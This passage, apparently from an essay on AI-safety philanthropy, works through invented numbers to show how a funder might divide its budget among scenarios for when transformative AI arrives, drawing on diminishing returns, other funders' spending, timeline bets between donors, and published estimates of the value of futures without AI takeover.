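The Bayesian answer is also awkward, because a small change in the weights can move the entire budget. In the constant-returns example, where success is worth the same in every scenario, the funder puts everything on Late when forecaster A has 59 per cent of the weight and everything on Early when A has 61 per cent. Near the switching point, the two options have almost the same expected value, so the funder loses little on average by choosing the wrong one. A large error in the weights is much more serious.

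### Objections to fixed budgets, and the replies

People who accept diversification can still object to fixed shares. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) considers a grantmaker that gives each cause a set amount every year. In a year when one cause gets better applications than another, the grantmaker turns down strong projects in the first while funding weak ones in the second.

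Dividing the budget equally every year can leave the invented funder with less of both kinds of preparation than the same money could buy. Suppose the funder gives Early and Late work equal budgets each year. In the first year, the last $1 million spent on Early achieves 3 units of Early preparation and the last $1 million spent on Late achieves 1 unit of Late preparation, with similar projects going unfunded on both sides. In the second year the figures are reversed. If the funder moves $1 million from Late to Early in the first year and moves it back in the second, Early gains 3 units and loses 1, while Late loses 1 and gains 3, so each ends up 2 units ahead. The funder doesn't need to decide how much a unit of one is worth in units of the other to see that this is an improvement.

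One remedy Sempere considers is to arrange trades between the grantmaker's worldviews, but the terms would depend on arbitrary things such as how hard each side bargains. Sempere prefers to estimate how much progress in each cause is worth and move money between causes until an extra dollar would do equal good in each, but concedes that nobody can yet do this well. Estimates were fairly advanced for global health but very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy had a partial answer in its "outlier opportunities" principle, which allows it to give up a modest, ordinary amount of good by one worldview's standards to do an unusually large amount by another's, though Sempere finds this inelegant. Sempere's preferred remedy is easier to apply to rival dates, because the funder can value Early and Late work on a single scale if both serve the same goal.

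In *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that one of Open Philanthropy's older worldview categories, helping people now while leaving animals out, has weak foundations. He would replace the categories with reducing suffering, reliably building up humanity's capacities, and taking long shots with very large payoffs. Choosing among these depends largely on empirical questions, such as how far to trust explicit expected-value calculations. Some readers replied that the capacity-building category would not support today's global health charities, because it would favour people more able to contribute over those in extreme poverty. Others said that many donors value saving lives for its own sake. Chappell answered that saving lives costs so much less in poor countries that it could still be the better way to build capacity.

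Chappell later suggested splitting off a new category only when there is a conflict of principle between different kinds of value. By that test, A, B and C should not have separate budgets merely because they predict different dates.

Chappell (2026), in *The train to crazy town*, defends diversification differently, by appealing to human error. Putting everything on the option with the best calculated value may suit an ideal reasoner, but people often can't find the flaw in a plausible argument. If each worldview gets a share of resources roughly proportional to its credibility, a mistaken one can waste only its own share. This argument does apply to forecasts. A funder that maximises expected value could spend its whole budget on the basis of a faulty model that predicts AI in 2027, while one that limits each scenario's share would spend only part of it. But if the model is right, the funder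 that sets limits gives up some expected good.

In the comments on *The train to crazy town*, one reader argued that the protection is unnecessary because maximising expected value already leads to diversification. Projects become less cost-effective as spending rises, so the best use of money changes. Another replied that almost all decision-makers in the field are too small for this to matter. The first reader asked why impact-focused grantmakers then make so many different grants. Whether betting on one estimate and splitting resources lead to different choices in practice depends heavily on which reader is right.

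In a 2021 interview, Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, defended diversification on institutional grounds, without claiming that it was philosophically rigorous. She thought Open Philanthropy was itself a bet on a new kind of thoughtful, intellectual philanthropy, and she did not want that bet to depend on one very specific idea of what doing good means. One team followed philosophical arguments wherever they led, and the other compared large numbers of causes using careful economic estimates, so that if one approach failed, the other might still succeed.

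Cotra's point also weakens the claim that philanthropists cannot go bankrupt. An organisation that told everyone to prepare for 2028 might lose its donors, best staff and influence over later decisions if nothing major had happened by 2030. The expected-value calculation should include that loss, which will be larger for an organisation that depends on other people's money than for a billionaire spending their own.

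### Trades between people who expect different dates

Two donors with separate budgets can sometimes both gain from their disagreement. *Trade between altruists with different AI timelines* describes an exchange between one donor who wants to fund AI safety urgently and another who thinks global health charities will remain the best use of money for decades. The second donor gives to AI safety until, say, 2030. If there has been no existential catastrophe by then, the first donor gives to global health until their donations exceed what the second gave, plus interest. Each cause gets more money when its supporter thinks it matters most.

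The invented forecasts show why both sides might agree. A donor who believes C gives $1 million now to a project chosen by a donor who believes A. In return, the second donor promises $2 million at the start of 2030 if transformative AI has not arrived. Forecast A puts the chance of having to pay at 50 per cent, so the second donor expects to repay $1 million on average, the same as the amount received, and gets the money while it is still useful. The first donor expects to receive $1.9 million on average, because C puts the chance of repayment at 95 per cent. Investing the original $1 million at a 5 per cent annual return would have produced less than $1.2 million by then.

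*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes one such trade from 2024. A donor who favoured animal charities sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, he must pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to the donor or an organisation of the donor's choice. Colbourn thought that artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and about 90 per cent likely to end in doom. The donor put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million per year. The donor calculated that the deal would be worthwhile if at least 60 per cent of the promised money arrived, and expected 90 per cent to arrive.

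Readers asked why Colbourn hadn't borrowed the money, since a loan would probably have cost less than repaying double. Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him without a steady income, and that he wanted to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. One critic thought the second reason made the bet less informative, because someone who wants publicity might accept terms that their beliefs alone would not justify.

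Guaranteeing the repayment is harder. Someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for a debt due afterwards. Colbourn offered to bet as much as $250,000, but he had heard that a contract using his house as collateral would probably be unenforceable. One reader pointed out that setting the money aside in advance defeats the purpose, because a donor who can lock away $20,000 to receive $10,000 could donate $10,000 of their own instead. These trades therefore work best between people who trust each other, or who will have income after the deadline that they could not easily spend today.

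Two donors who disagree only about timelines should also tie repayment to the arrival of transformative AI, and agree beforehand on how to define it and who will judge whether it has arrived. Colbourn's bet depends on whether there is a catastrophe as well as on dates. He has to pay if people survive, even if transformative AI arrives in 2027 as he expected and turns out to be harmless.

People can trade work as well as money. *kaseyshibayama's Shortform*, an online post, gives the hypothetical example of a highly experienced researcher who expects the critical period to come in 20 to 30 years, and so spends much of her time building up the AI safety community. A less experienced researcher thinks the critical period has already begun and looks for a job with immediate impact. Both might be better off if they swapped, with the experienced researcher doing the urgent research and the less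 experienced one doing the work that takes decades to produce results. An advantage of this trade is that neither has to wait years for the other to do their part, though either could still change their mind and return to their original plan.

Donors have to make all of these deals before the dispute is settled. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes* compares such agreements to insurance, which a homeowner can buy only before lightning strikes the house. Once transformative AI has arrived, a donor who believes C has no reason to accept A's terms. If 2029 ends without it, a donor who believes A can no longer buy any preparation for Early.

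## How much to give each scenario: diminishing returns and the size of the funder

Diminishing returns are a reason to split a budget among rival forecasts. They also determine how much each scenario should get, if the funder can estimate how fast returns diminish and how much others already spend.

### Making the last dollar equally valuable

Suppose the invented funder has tentatively divided its $100 million, and one more dollar for Late would do more expected good than the last dollar it gave to Early. It should move that dollar from Early to Late. Each move means the next dollar for Late would do slightly less expected good, and the last dollar left in Early does slightly more. The funder should keep moving money until the last dollar does equal expected good in every scenario that receives any. A scenario gets nothing if even its first dollar would do less expected good than that.

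Open Philanthropy applied this rule to global health. It converted health and income gains into a single unit, then moved money between causes until the last dollar did about the same good in each (Oehlsen 2024, *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*). In Oehlsen's hypothetical example, a grantmaker chooses between treating malaria in sub-Saharan Africa and treating childhood cancer in the United States. Seasonal malaria prevention costs $5 to $6.50 per child per year, so the grantmaker starts there and turns to cancer only when the cheap ways of saving children from malaria have run out. Oehlsen says no existing philanthropic organisation is large enough to reach that point.

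To get dollar amounts from the rule, the funder needs a formula for diminishing returns. A common choice is logarithmic returns, where every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. Let *p* be a scenario's probability and *x* the total spending on it. If the scenario happens, that spending achieves *k* × ln *x* units of good, where *k* is a constant, and one more dollar adds *k* / *x*. The expected good from one more dollar is therefore

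*p* × *k* / *x*.

Assume for now that effort has equal leverage in all three scenarios, so *k* is the same in each. The last dollar is then equally valuable in every scenario when *p* / *x* is equal across them, so total spending on each should be proportional to its probability. If nobody else is spending, the pooled weights of 25, 30 and 45 per cent give $25 million to Early, $30 million to Middle and $45 million to Late. Under constant returns, the same division reduced the funder's expected good by a fifth.

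### How fast returns diminish

In essays for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Cotton-Barratt argued that logarithmic returns are a good first approximation for any field with many separate problems. The argument assumes that the problems range from very easy to thousands of times harder, and that the hard ones are no more rewarding than the easy ones. If about as many problems need 10 to 100 days of work as need 100 to 1,000, each tenfold increase in effort solves about the same number of additional problems. The pattern holds roughly even if researchers can't tell which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt simulated 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before, with researchers working on all of them at once. Further work was about a quarter as valuable after 1,000 units of effort as after 200, compared with a fifth on an exact logarithmic curve.

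Some historical evidence fits the logarithmic approximation. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has stayed roughly level while spending on drug discovery has grown exponentially, though there may be other reasons for this. But the approximation is least accurate at the beginning and end of a field's life. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted the leading contributors to scientific fields and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones, where returns diminish more slowly.

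In a more general formula that covers all these cases, a 1 per cent rise in total spending lowers the value of the next dollar by *η* per cent. Logarithmic returns have an *η* of 1, and constant returns have an *η* of 0. With no other funders, the best division gives each scenario money in proportion to *p* raised to the power 1/*η*. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy used an *η* of 0.375 for GiveWell's charities in 2021, and that it later tended to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money does twice the good corresponds to an *η* of about 0.7.

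| How returns diminish | *η* | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | $0 | $0 | $100m |
| Open Philanthropy's 2021 figure for GiveWell | 0.375 | $13m | $22m | $65m |
| Square root | 0.5 | $18m | $25m | $57m |
| Karnofsky's guess | 0.7 | $22m | $28m | $50m |
| Logarithmic | 1 | $25m | $30m | $45m |
| Faster than logarithmic | 2 | $29m | $32m | $39m |

Betting everything on Late and matching the probabilities are thus two points on one scale, and two people with identical forecasts can split their money differently just because they disagree about *η*. A grantmaker can roughly estimate its own *η* from the applications it rejects. If accepting projects half as good would let it spend twice as much in total, its returns are logarithmic (*η* = 1). If its *η* were GiveWell's 0.375, the same change would let it spend more than six times as much.

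There is very little evidence on how quickly returns diminish in AI safety. Karnofsky's 2016 figure was only an intuition. In *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas*, Dickens (2016) guessed that biosecurity and AI safety together could absorb about $200 million a year without returns falling much, when AI safety research received less than $10 million. He based this on the American government's spending of about $6 billion a year on biosecurity, and on a survey whose respondents rated AI more than twice as likely as pandemics to cause human extinction. In a comment on *Against much financial risk tolerance*, an Open Philanthropy employee disputed that returns across Open Philanthropy's grants diminish faster than logarithmically, partly because of how returns add up across smaller causes.

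None of these figures comes from measuring what AI safety grants achieved, and the two from 2016 describe a tiny field. Different kinds of work may also have different curves. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, compare a charity that distributes bednets with one that researches malaria treatments. In their made-up numbers, the value per dollar falls from 1,100 for the first $10 million to 1,000 for the second at the bednet charity, but from 2,000 to 500 at the research charity, because there may not be enough specialists to hire. AI safety research also depends on scarce specialists. The logarithmic curve is a reasonable default, but the funder's staff should check whether a grant still looks good at an *η* of 0.5.

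### Counting what other people spend

The value of the next project depends on how many good ones already have funding from any source, so the rule applies to total spending. Suppose others already spend $200 million on Early, $60 million on Middle and $20 million on Late (these figures are invented too). Dividing each pooled probability, in per cent, by the millions of dollars already spent gives the relative value of the next dollar, which is 25 / 200 = 0.125 for Early, 30 / 60 = 0.5 for Middle and 45 / 20 = 2.25 for Late.

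The funder's first dollar is worth 4.5 times as much in Late as in Middle, the next best scenario. Late stays the best use of money until its total reaches $90 million, where 45 / 90 = 0.5 and Middle is equally good. The funder's first $70 million should therefore go to Late. After that, Middle and Late should share the money so that their totals stay in the ratio 30 to 45. If the funder has $100 million, the two scenarios will have 60 + 20 + 100 = $180 million in total, which should be split into $72 million for Middle and $108 million for Late. Others have already given $60 million to Middle and $20 million to Late, so the funder should add $12 million and $88 million. Early gets nothing until the value of the next dollar elsewhere has fallen to 0.125. This happens when Middle has $240 million and Late has $360 million, which would take $520 million from the funder.

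| Weights used (Early / Middle / Late) | What others spend | Best division of the invented funder's $100m |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled: 25 / 30 / 45 | Nothing | $25m / $30m / $45m |
| Pooled: 25 / 30 / 45 | $200m / $60m / $20m | $0 / $12m / $88m |
| A alone: 50 / 30 / 20 | $200m / $60m / $20m | $0 / $48m / $52m |
| C alone: 5 / 25 / 70 | $200m / $60m / $20m | $0 / $0 / $100m |
| Pooled: 25 / 30 / 45 | $20m / $60m / $200m | $62m / $38m / $0 |

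Even a funder who fully trusts A, and so thinks Early is the most likely scenario, should give Early nothing while others spend $200 million on it. The last row has the same forecast as the second, but with others' spending on Early and Late swapped, and Early receives most of the money instead of none.

Knowing what others spend can matter more than knowing which forecaster is right. Judged by the pooled weights, a funder that used A's division would fall about 7 per cent short of the best possible result, and one that used C's would fall less than 1 per cent short. A funder that ignored what others spend and divided its money 25/30/45 would fall 16 per cent short.

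People disagree about this as well. In his Forethought essay, Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk hedge so strongly against AI arriving early that they may in effect be betting on it, though he admits that the full range of their work is hard to see. One reader replied that they hedge badly because, in that reader's experience, hardly any research on problems other than alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) addresses how to solve those problems if AI came soon.

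### Small donors, large foundations and governments

A donor with $1 million should give it all to Late. The gift raises Late's total from $20 million to $21 million, and the next dollar there is still worth more than four times as much as a dollar for Middle. Splitting the $1 million 25/30/45 as a hedge would do only about half as much expected good.

American charities received $557 billion in 2023. The philosopher Patrick Wu argues that one person's entire salary is such a small part of this total that doubling the gift should do about twice as much good, and halving it about half as much. *The one charity theorem* allows an exception for charities so small that even a modest donation uses up their best opportunities, but adds that the argument for concentrating may still apply to whole classes of charity. It also extends the argument to gifts of time, though personal satisfaction matters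 more when people give their time.

The field can end up diversified even if every small donor specialises. Suppose a hundred donors each give $1 million to a single scenario, one after another, and can see what earlier donors gave. The first seventy choose Late, and the rest choose whichever of Middle and Late is further behind. Together they give $12 million to Middle and $88 million to Late, just as the single large funder would. The donors need up-to-date information, because if all hundred act on last year's figures, they will all choose Late.

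A large funder can't rely on others to correct the balance in this way, because its own money changes which scenario is most neglected. Tomasik notes that the best charity for a big donor's first dollar may no longer be the best after $100,000, and that a new charity cannot grow quickly however much money it receives. He also recommends that big donors try several new charities to learn which work. Dickens accepted this reasoning but doubted that it justified funding many causes in practice. He estimated that campaigns for farm animals were about a thousand times as effective as one of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants. In the invented example, a dollar for Late is at first only 18 times as valuable as a dollar for Early, and a funder with $520 million would close the gap completely.

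Governments are often larger still. A government with $1 billion that faced the same pattern of spending should add $120 million to Early, $324 million to Middle and $556 million to Late, bringing the totals to $320 million, $384 million and $576 million. It would have to prepare for all three scenarios even if nobody in it wanted to hedge. Ord reached a similar view, without the arithmetic, in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. He thinks governments should hedge against early AI while also building institutions, treaties and technical approaches that may take many years.

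### When funders react to one another

So far the other funders' spending has been fixed, but they may change their plans in response to a gift. Suppose the $1 million donor gives to Late first, and the $100 million funder then adjusts its own gifts to bring the totals back into balance. Middle and Late now have $181 million between them, so the funder gives $12.4 million to Middle and $87.6 million to Late. In effect, $400,000 of the donor's $1 million has gone to Middle. If the donor had chosen Early, the large funder would have kept its gifts the same, because it gives nothing to Early that it could withdraw.

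Some donors want this to happen. *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin* suggests that a donor who trusts a large funder's judgement can give to one of its grantees and ask the funder to reduce its own grant by the same amount, so that the funder decides where the extra money goes. But a donor who disagrees with the funder's forecast will be unhappy if the gift ends up paying for something else.

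Large funders can avoid displacing others by fixing their contribution in advance. Open Philanthropy (2021) planned to give $500 million a year through GiveWell and said that modest changes in GiveWell's other fundraising would not alter the figure. But after the stock market fell, it gave $350 million in 2022 instead. According to Berger and Favaloro, Alexander Berger felt partly responsible for GiveWell's funding gap because he thought that announcing the larger plan had led some other donors to hold off on giving.

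Funders with different forecasts can also undo part of each other's work. Suppose two funders have $50 million each and nobody else funds the field. One believes forecast A and the other believes forecast C, and each adjusts its plan to the other's until neither wants to change. The funder who believes C puts everything into Late. The funder who believes A sees that Late is already well funded, and gives $31 million to Early and $19 million to Middle. With the full $100 million, the first would give Middle $25 million and the second would give it $30 million. Middle gets less when they act separately because each concentrates on the scenario that the other neglects. If they agreed instead to spend $27.5 million on Early, $27.5 million on Middle and $45 million on Late, both would expect to do more good by their own forecasts.

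### Minimum sizes and rising returns

The rule of equal last dollars assumes that returns fall from the start, which isn't true of a project with a minimum useful size, such as a secure laboratory. Suppose nobody else is spending, and preparing for each of the three invented scenarios takes a $60 million institute that is worthless unless finished. Dividing $100 million 25/30/45 would achieve nothing in any scenario. The funder should build the institute for Late, the most likely scenario at 45 per cent, and find another use for the remaining $40 million. It would need $120 million to cover Middle too, and $180 million to cover all three.

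S-shaped returns are harder to spot. A research programme may make little progress with a few staff, improve quickly as it grows and then level off. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely and each needs its own programme, which has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on $25 million and a 50 per cent chance on $50 million. A funder with $50 million could give each programme $25 million. The last dollar would be equally valuable in both, so the rule would appear to be satisfied, but the chance of success would be only 5 per cent. Putting all the money into one programme would raise it to 25 per cent, since there is a 50 per cent chance that the programme is the one needed and a 50 per cent chance that it succeeds. A funder with $100 million could give each programme $50 million and have a 50 per cent chance of success in either scenario. Where returns rise before they fall, the funder has to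 compare the total results of complete plans as well as the value of the last dollar.

Dickens thinks that most charitable work goes through a stage of rising returns, but that few charities are still in it. *GiveWell and partial funding* concludes that any large foundation that does expect its returns to keep rising with scale should give its money to bigger, more established organisations in the field instead of making its own grants.

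Thresholds matter less when nobody knows where they are. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* considers a single unsolved problem whose difficulty researchers cannot estimate even roughly. The chance of success then rises gradually with spending, even though the problem is all or nothing. Cotton-Barratt argues that expected returns are often close to logarithmic in such cases. A funder should consider minimum sizes when it knows them, as it can for a laboratory or a training programme. For a research question that might take $5 million or $5 billion, the smooth curve is still a fair guide.

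The logarithmic curve is unrealistic when spending is close to zero. Taken literally, it makes the first dollar in an empty field infinitely valuable, so every scenario with any probability must get some money. A fourth scenario with a one-in-a-thousand chance would receive $100,000 from the invented funder, even if that were too little to do anything useful.

### Work that helps in more than one scenario

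The calculations also treat Early, Middle and Late work as separate, although much of it overlaps. One reply to Ord's Forethought essay claims that work aimed at short timelines is usually still useful if AI arrives later, and that work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI arrives soon.

Such overlap can considerably change how the invented funder should divide its money. Suppose each dollar spent on Early also does as much good in Middle and in Late as 25 cents spent directly on each. The $200 million that others spend on Early then adds the equivalent of $50 million to each of the other two scenarios, which makes both less neglected. The funder's own spending on Early would also help in all three scenarios. The best division of the $100 million becomes $2 million for Middle, $98 million for Late and still nothing for Early. A dollar for Early is now worth 97 per cent as much as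 the last dollar spent elsewhere, up from 30 per cent without the overlap. If the overlap were 30 cents instead of 25, Early would start to receive money.

The staff will have to estimate the overlap grant by grant. An emergency plan written for today's AI companies will probably be useless by 2040, but a security engineer trained with an Early grant could still be working in the field.

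## Giving more weight to scenarios where effort matters most

The formula for the value of the next dollar, *p* × *k* / *x*, has so far used the same *k* for Early, Middle and Late. This assumes that a given effort would do equal good in every scenario, which is unlikely. For example, a small team of security experts might change how a company handles its most dangerous system in 2028 but have no influence over a government project in 2045.

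The constant *k* stands for leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if a particular scenario is the true one, leaving aside how likely that scenario is. A scenario's planning weight is its probability multiplied by its leverage:

planning weight = *p* × *k*, rescaled so that the weights of all the scenarios add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose the invented funder decides that effort has three times as much leverage in Early as in Middle or Late. The pooled probabilities of 25, 30 and 45 per cent become 75, 30 and 45, which rescale to planning weights of 50, 20 and 30 per cent. With logarithmic returns and no other funders, Early should get $50 million instead of $25 million. The forecast hasn't changed, so the funder should still say that Early is the least likely scenario if asked when it expects transformative AI.

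### Two models from 2015

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) was an early attempt to put numbers on leverage. Cotton-Barratt compared safety work for AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with work for AI that arrives "later", in the 50 years after that. He left out futures with no human-level AI in those 70 years, because current work probably matters less in them.

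His first model assumes that extra work today doesn't affect how much others do. It also assumes roughly logarithmic returns, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. The value of soon work divided by the value of later work is then the product of three ratios:

(probability of soon / probability of later) × (relevance of present work to soon / relevance to later) × (total resources for later / total resources for soon).

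The relevance ratio accounts for how hard it is to do useful work on a distant problem. Ord (2014) called this difficulty nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that the main danger lay elsewhere or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

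The resources ratio is inverted relative to the other two because each unit of work is worth less when the total is larger. A reader of Ord's essay had made the same point in 2014. If AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research will happen more than 20 years from now, one person's research makes up a larger share of the total if AI arrives in 10 years.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

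| Ratio | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total resources by the time of need, later to soon | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. In this model, extra work on the scenario where AI arrives soon was about three times as valuable as extra work on the scenario where it arrives later, although the later scenario was about four and a half times as likely.

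The second model assumes that work attracts more work. Each problem's total grows exponentially, and anyone who raises the total by 1 per cent today keeps it 1 per cent higher from then on. Because returns are logarithmic, that 1 per cent is worth the same whenever AI arrives. Extra work is therefore most valuable where the existing total is smallest. If people have already put 100 years of labour into the soon problem and 300 into the later one, an extra year raises the first total by 1 per cent and the second by only a third of 1 per cent. The ratio of values becomes

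(probability of soon / probability of later) × (past work on later / past work on soon),

or 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Later work now comes out about one and a half times as valuable as soon work.

Cotton-Barratt chose assumptions that err in opposite directions, and expected the truth to lie between the two results. He concluded that preparing for AI to arrive early and preparing for it to arrive later were of similar value, at least in that neither was hundreds of times better. In his view, the models weakly supported doing more to prepare for early arrival. He also thought that people preparing for a later arrival should put much of their effort into attracting others to the field.

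Even that cautious conclusion depends on a few guesses. Combining the lowest estimates in the table gives 0.12 for the first model, and combining the highest gives 153. The assumption about returns matters almost as much. If returns follow a square root (an *η* of 0.5) instead of a logarithm, ten times the total resources reduces the value of extra work by a factor of only about 3.2. The first model's result then falls from 3.3 to 1.04, which gives soon work almost no advantage.

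### How the inputs have changed

More than half of Cotton-Barratt's soon period, which ends in 2035, has passed. When Ord wrote in 2014, 174 surveyed experts had given a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. The Metaculus forecast is now about 2033 for its definition of AGI. If that is right, AI is more likely to arrive in the soon period than in the later one, and the probability ratio is above 1 instead of 0.22. With the other inputs unchanged, the first model's result would rise to more than 15 and the second's to more than 3.

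Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts would change the ratio much less. Under their own definition, they put the overall chance at roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065, which implies a probability ratio of no more than 0.5. That would give at most 7.5 in the first model and 1.5 in the second, so a funder who trusts these experts can still get opposite recommendations from the two models.

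The estimate of past work is also out of date. In 2015 the median guess was that three times as much work had gone into the later problem as into the soon one. The field has grown enormously since then, and Ord suspects that much of it is in effect betting on early AI. A reader of the online copy of a 2026 research note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, similarly had the impression that the community significantly neglects medium and long timelines. If soon and later were equally likely, and three times as much work had gone into soon, the growth model would value soon work at 0.33 times later work, making later work three times as valuable.

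The ratio of total resources between early and late arrival could have moved either way. Recent spending has increased the total for an early arrival, but if the field keeps growing, far more people will have worked on the problem before a late arrival.

The relevance ratio has probably moved in favour of early scenarios. In 2015, researchers preparing for AI "soon" still had to imagine systems up to 20 years away. Researchers preparing for 2028 can experiment on models that may be similar to the ones that matter, while those preparing for 2045 still have to guess what the systems will be like. But Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even very incomplete research agendas could be useful if AI comes soon, because AI systems could continue the work. This would make some Late work valuable in Early too, but only if AI systems become good enough at safety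 research, and trustworthy enough, before they become dangerous.

### What a future without AI takeover is worth

Cotton-Barratt's models count only the chance of averting a catastrophe. The philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor also ask how good the future would be afterwards, in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compare futures in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and distinguish two ways of improving them. One is to reduce the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. The other is to make the future better if there is no takeover, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. The value of each is a product:

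takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover.

Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point does twice as much good if the future without a takeover is twice as valuable. People who say that early scenarios have the most leverage usually mean that takeover risk is higher in them and fewer people are working on it. Both may be true, but they affect only how much the risk can be reduced, not how valuable the future would be without a takeover.

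To estimate the second factor, MacAskill and Taylor use a scale on which a future with AI takeover is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1. They assume that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best, and that reaching such a future requires avoiding several failures. For every date, each of them estimated four probabilities, each conditional on the previous conditions holding, and multiplied them.

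| Estimates for 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling almost everything | 76 / 80 / 75% | 80.1 / 86.5 / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97 / 96 / 95% | 98.5 / 97 / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57 / 65 / 55% | 16 / 19.5 / 13.7% |
| People neither corrupt those values nor fail to reach good compromises | 50 / 55 / 40% | 34.5 / 41.6 / 40.1% |
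| Resulting value of the future | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Both put the most valuable futures in 2035. The first row shows how that can happen. For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85 per cent chance of gaining a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and a 22 per cent chance of a takeover by a tiny group if it does. For China the figures are 10 and 50 per cent. The total risk of a takeover is 0.85 × 22 + 0.10 × 50, or about 24 per cent, which leaves the 76 per cent in the table. Taylor expects slower progress and better preparation to cut the risk of an American coup to 10 per cent by 2035, but also expects China's chance of dominating to rise to 30 per cent. By 2045 Taylor puts China's chance at 50 per cent, and its greater influence cancels out the benefit of extra time.

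The estimates also depend on moral and political judgements. Someone who thought American and Chinese leaders were equally likely to concentrate power would have much less reason to rate 2045 below 2035.

More time also lets governments and researchers learn more about the problem, and sometimes they need years to find a simple answer. Toby Ord gives a Cold War example in Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to reduce their bomber fleets in a way the other could verify. Eventually somebody thought of sawing the planes in half where the other side's spy planes could see them.

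MacAskill and Taylor call their work a rough research note. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, slightly more than the published value of 0.14. A more serious problem is that neither is confident about the inputs. Before making the estimates, they thought it likely that longer timelines would lead to better futures. They now say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily put the short timeline first. They consider the numbers less important than the general point that the value of what is saved also matters.

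### Applying the estimates to the invented funder

The invented funder can use these values as leverage if it assumes that its work would reduce takeover risk by the same amount in every scenario. Taylor's values give 25 × 0.21 = 5.25 for Early, 30 × 0.27 = 8.1 for Middle and 45 × 0.14 = 6.3 for Late. Dividing each by the total of 19.65 gives planning weights of about 27, 41 and 32 per cent. MacAskill's values give 22, 40 and 38 per cent. His values are a fifth to a third of Taylor's, mainly because he is much less optimistic about who will have power, but the weights depend only on the ratios between the scenarios' values.

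Under either set of estimates, Middle replaces Late as the scenario with the largest share. If the staff used 0.157 for Late instead of 0.14, Late's weight would be about 35 per cent by Taylor's estimates, and Middle would still come first.

The dates fit the scenarios only roughly, since 2027 and 2035 are single years within Early and Middle. The fit is worst for Late, where 2045 also stands for 2060 and 2100. Full automation of AI research may also come some time before AI transforms civilisation.

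Work against AI takeover has zero leverage in the part of Late where transformative AI never arrives, because it achieves nothing there. If the staff think this part makes up a third of Late's 45 per cent, only 30 percentage points count, and the planning weights under Taylor's values are 30, 46 and 24 per cent. It would be a significant mistake for the funder to treat all of Late as a date to prepare for.

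The calculation that accounts for other people's spending can use planning weights instead of probabilities. In the invented case where others already spend most on Early, the pooled probabilities alone gave $12 million of the funder's money to Middle and $88 million to Late. With Taylor's values, Middle gets $41 million, Late gets $59 million and Early still gets nothing.

The formula already includes other people's spending in *x*, so the staff should leave it out of *k* to avoid counting crowding twice. Taylor's and MacAskill's values leave it out because they describe only what the future would be worth, but Cotton-Barratt's resources ratio of 10 does not, since it measures how much work others will do.

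### Why researchers and funders may prefer different scenarios

The assumption of equal risk reduction is probably wrong. Taylor estimates that 2035 futures are worth 29 per cent more than 2027 ones, and MacAskill estimates 54 per cent more. Leaving probabilities aside, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027 to justify working on 2027 instead.

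MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Such people will be scarce if AI research is automated soon. Many already have influence through their work at or with the leading companies, which they might lose later if a government or another country took over the most important projects.

Money is less useful at short notice because new organisations need time to hire and train people. MacAskill and Taylor doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. If advanced AI arrives later, there is more time to build organisations. Progress would probably also be slower, in which case funders might spend years paying for AI systems to do safety research under human control. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035.

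The table shows how much this could change the planning weights for someone who accepts the invented funder's pooled probabilities and Taylor's values. Its assumptions about risk reduction are also invented.

| Assumed risk reduction | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all three scenarios | 27% | 41% | 32% |
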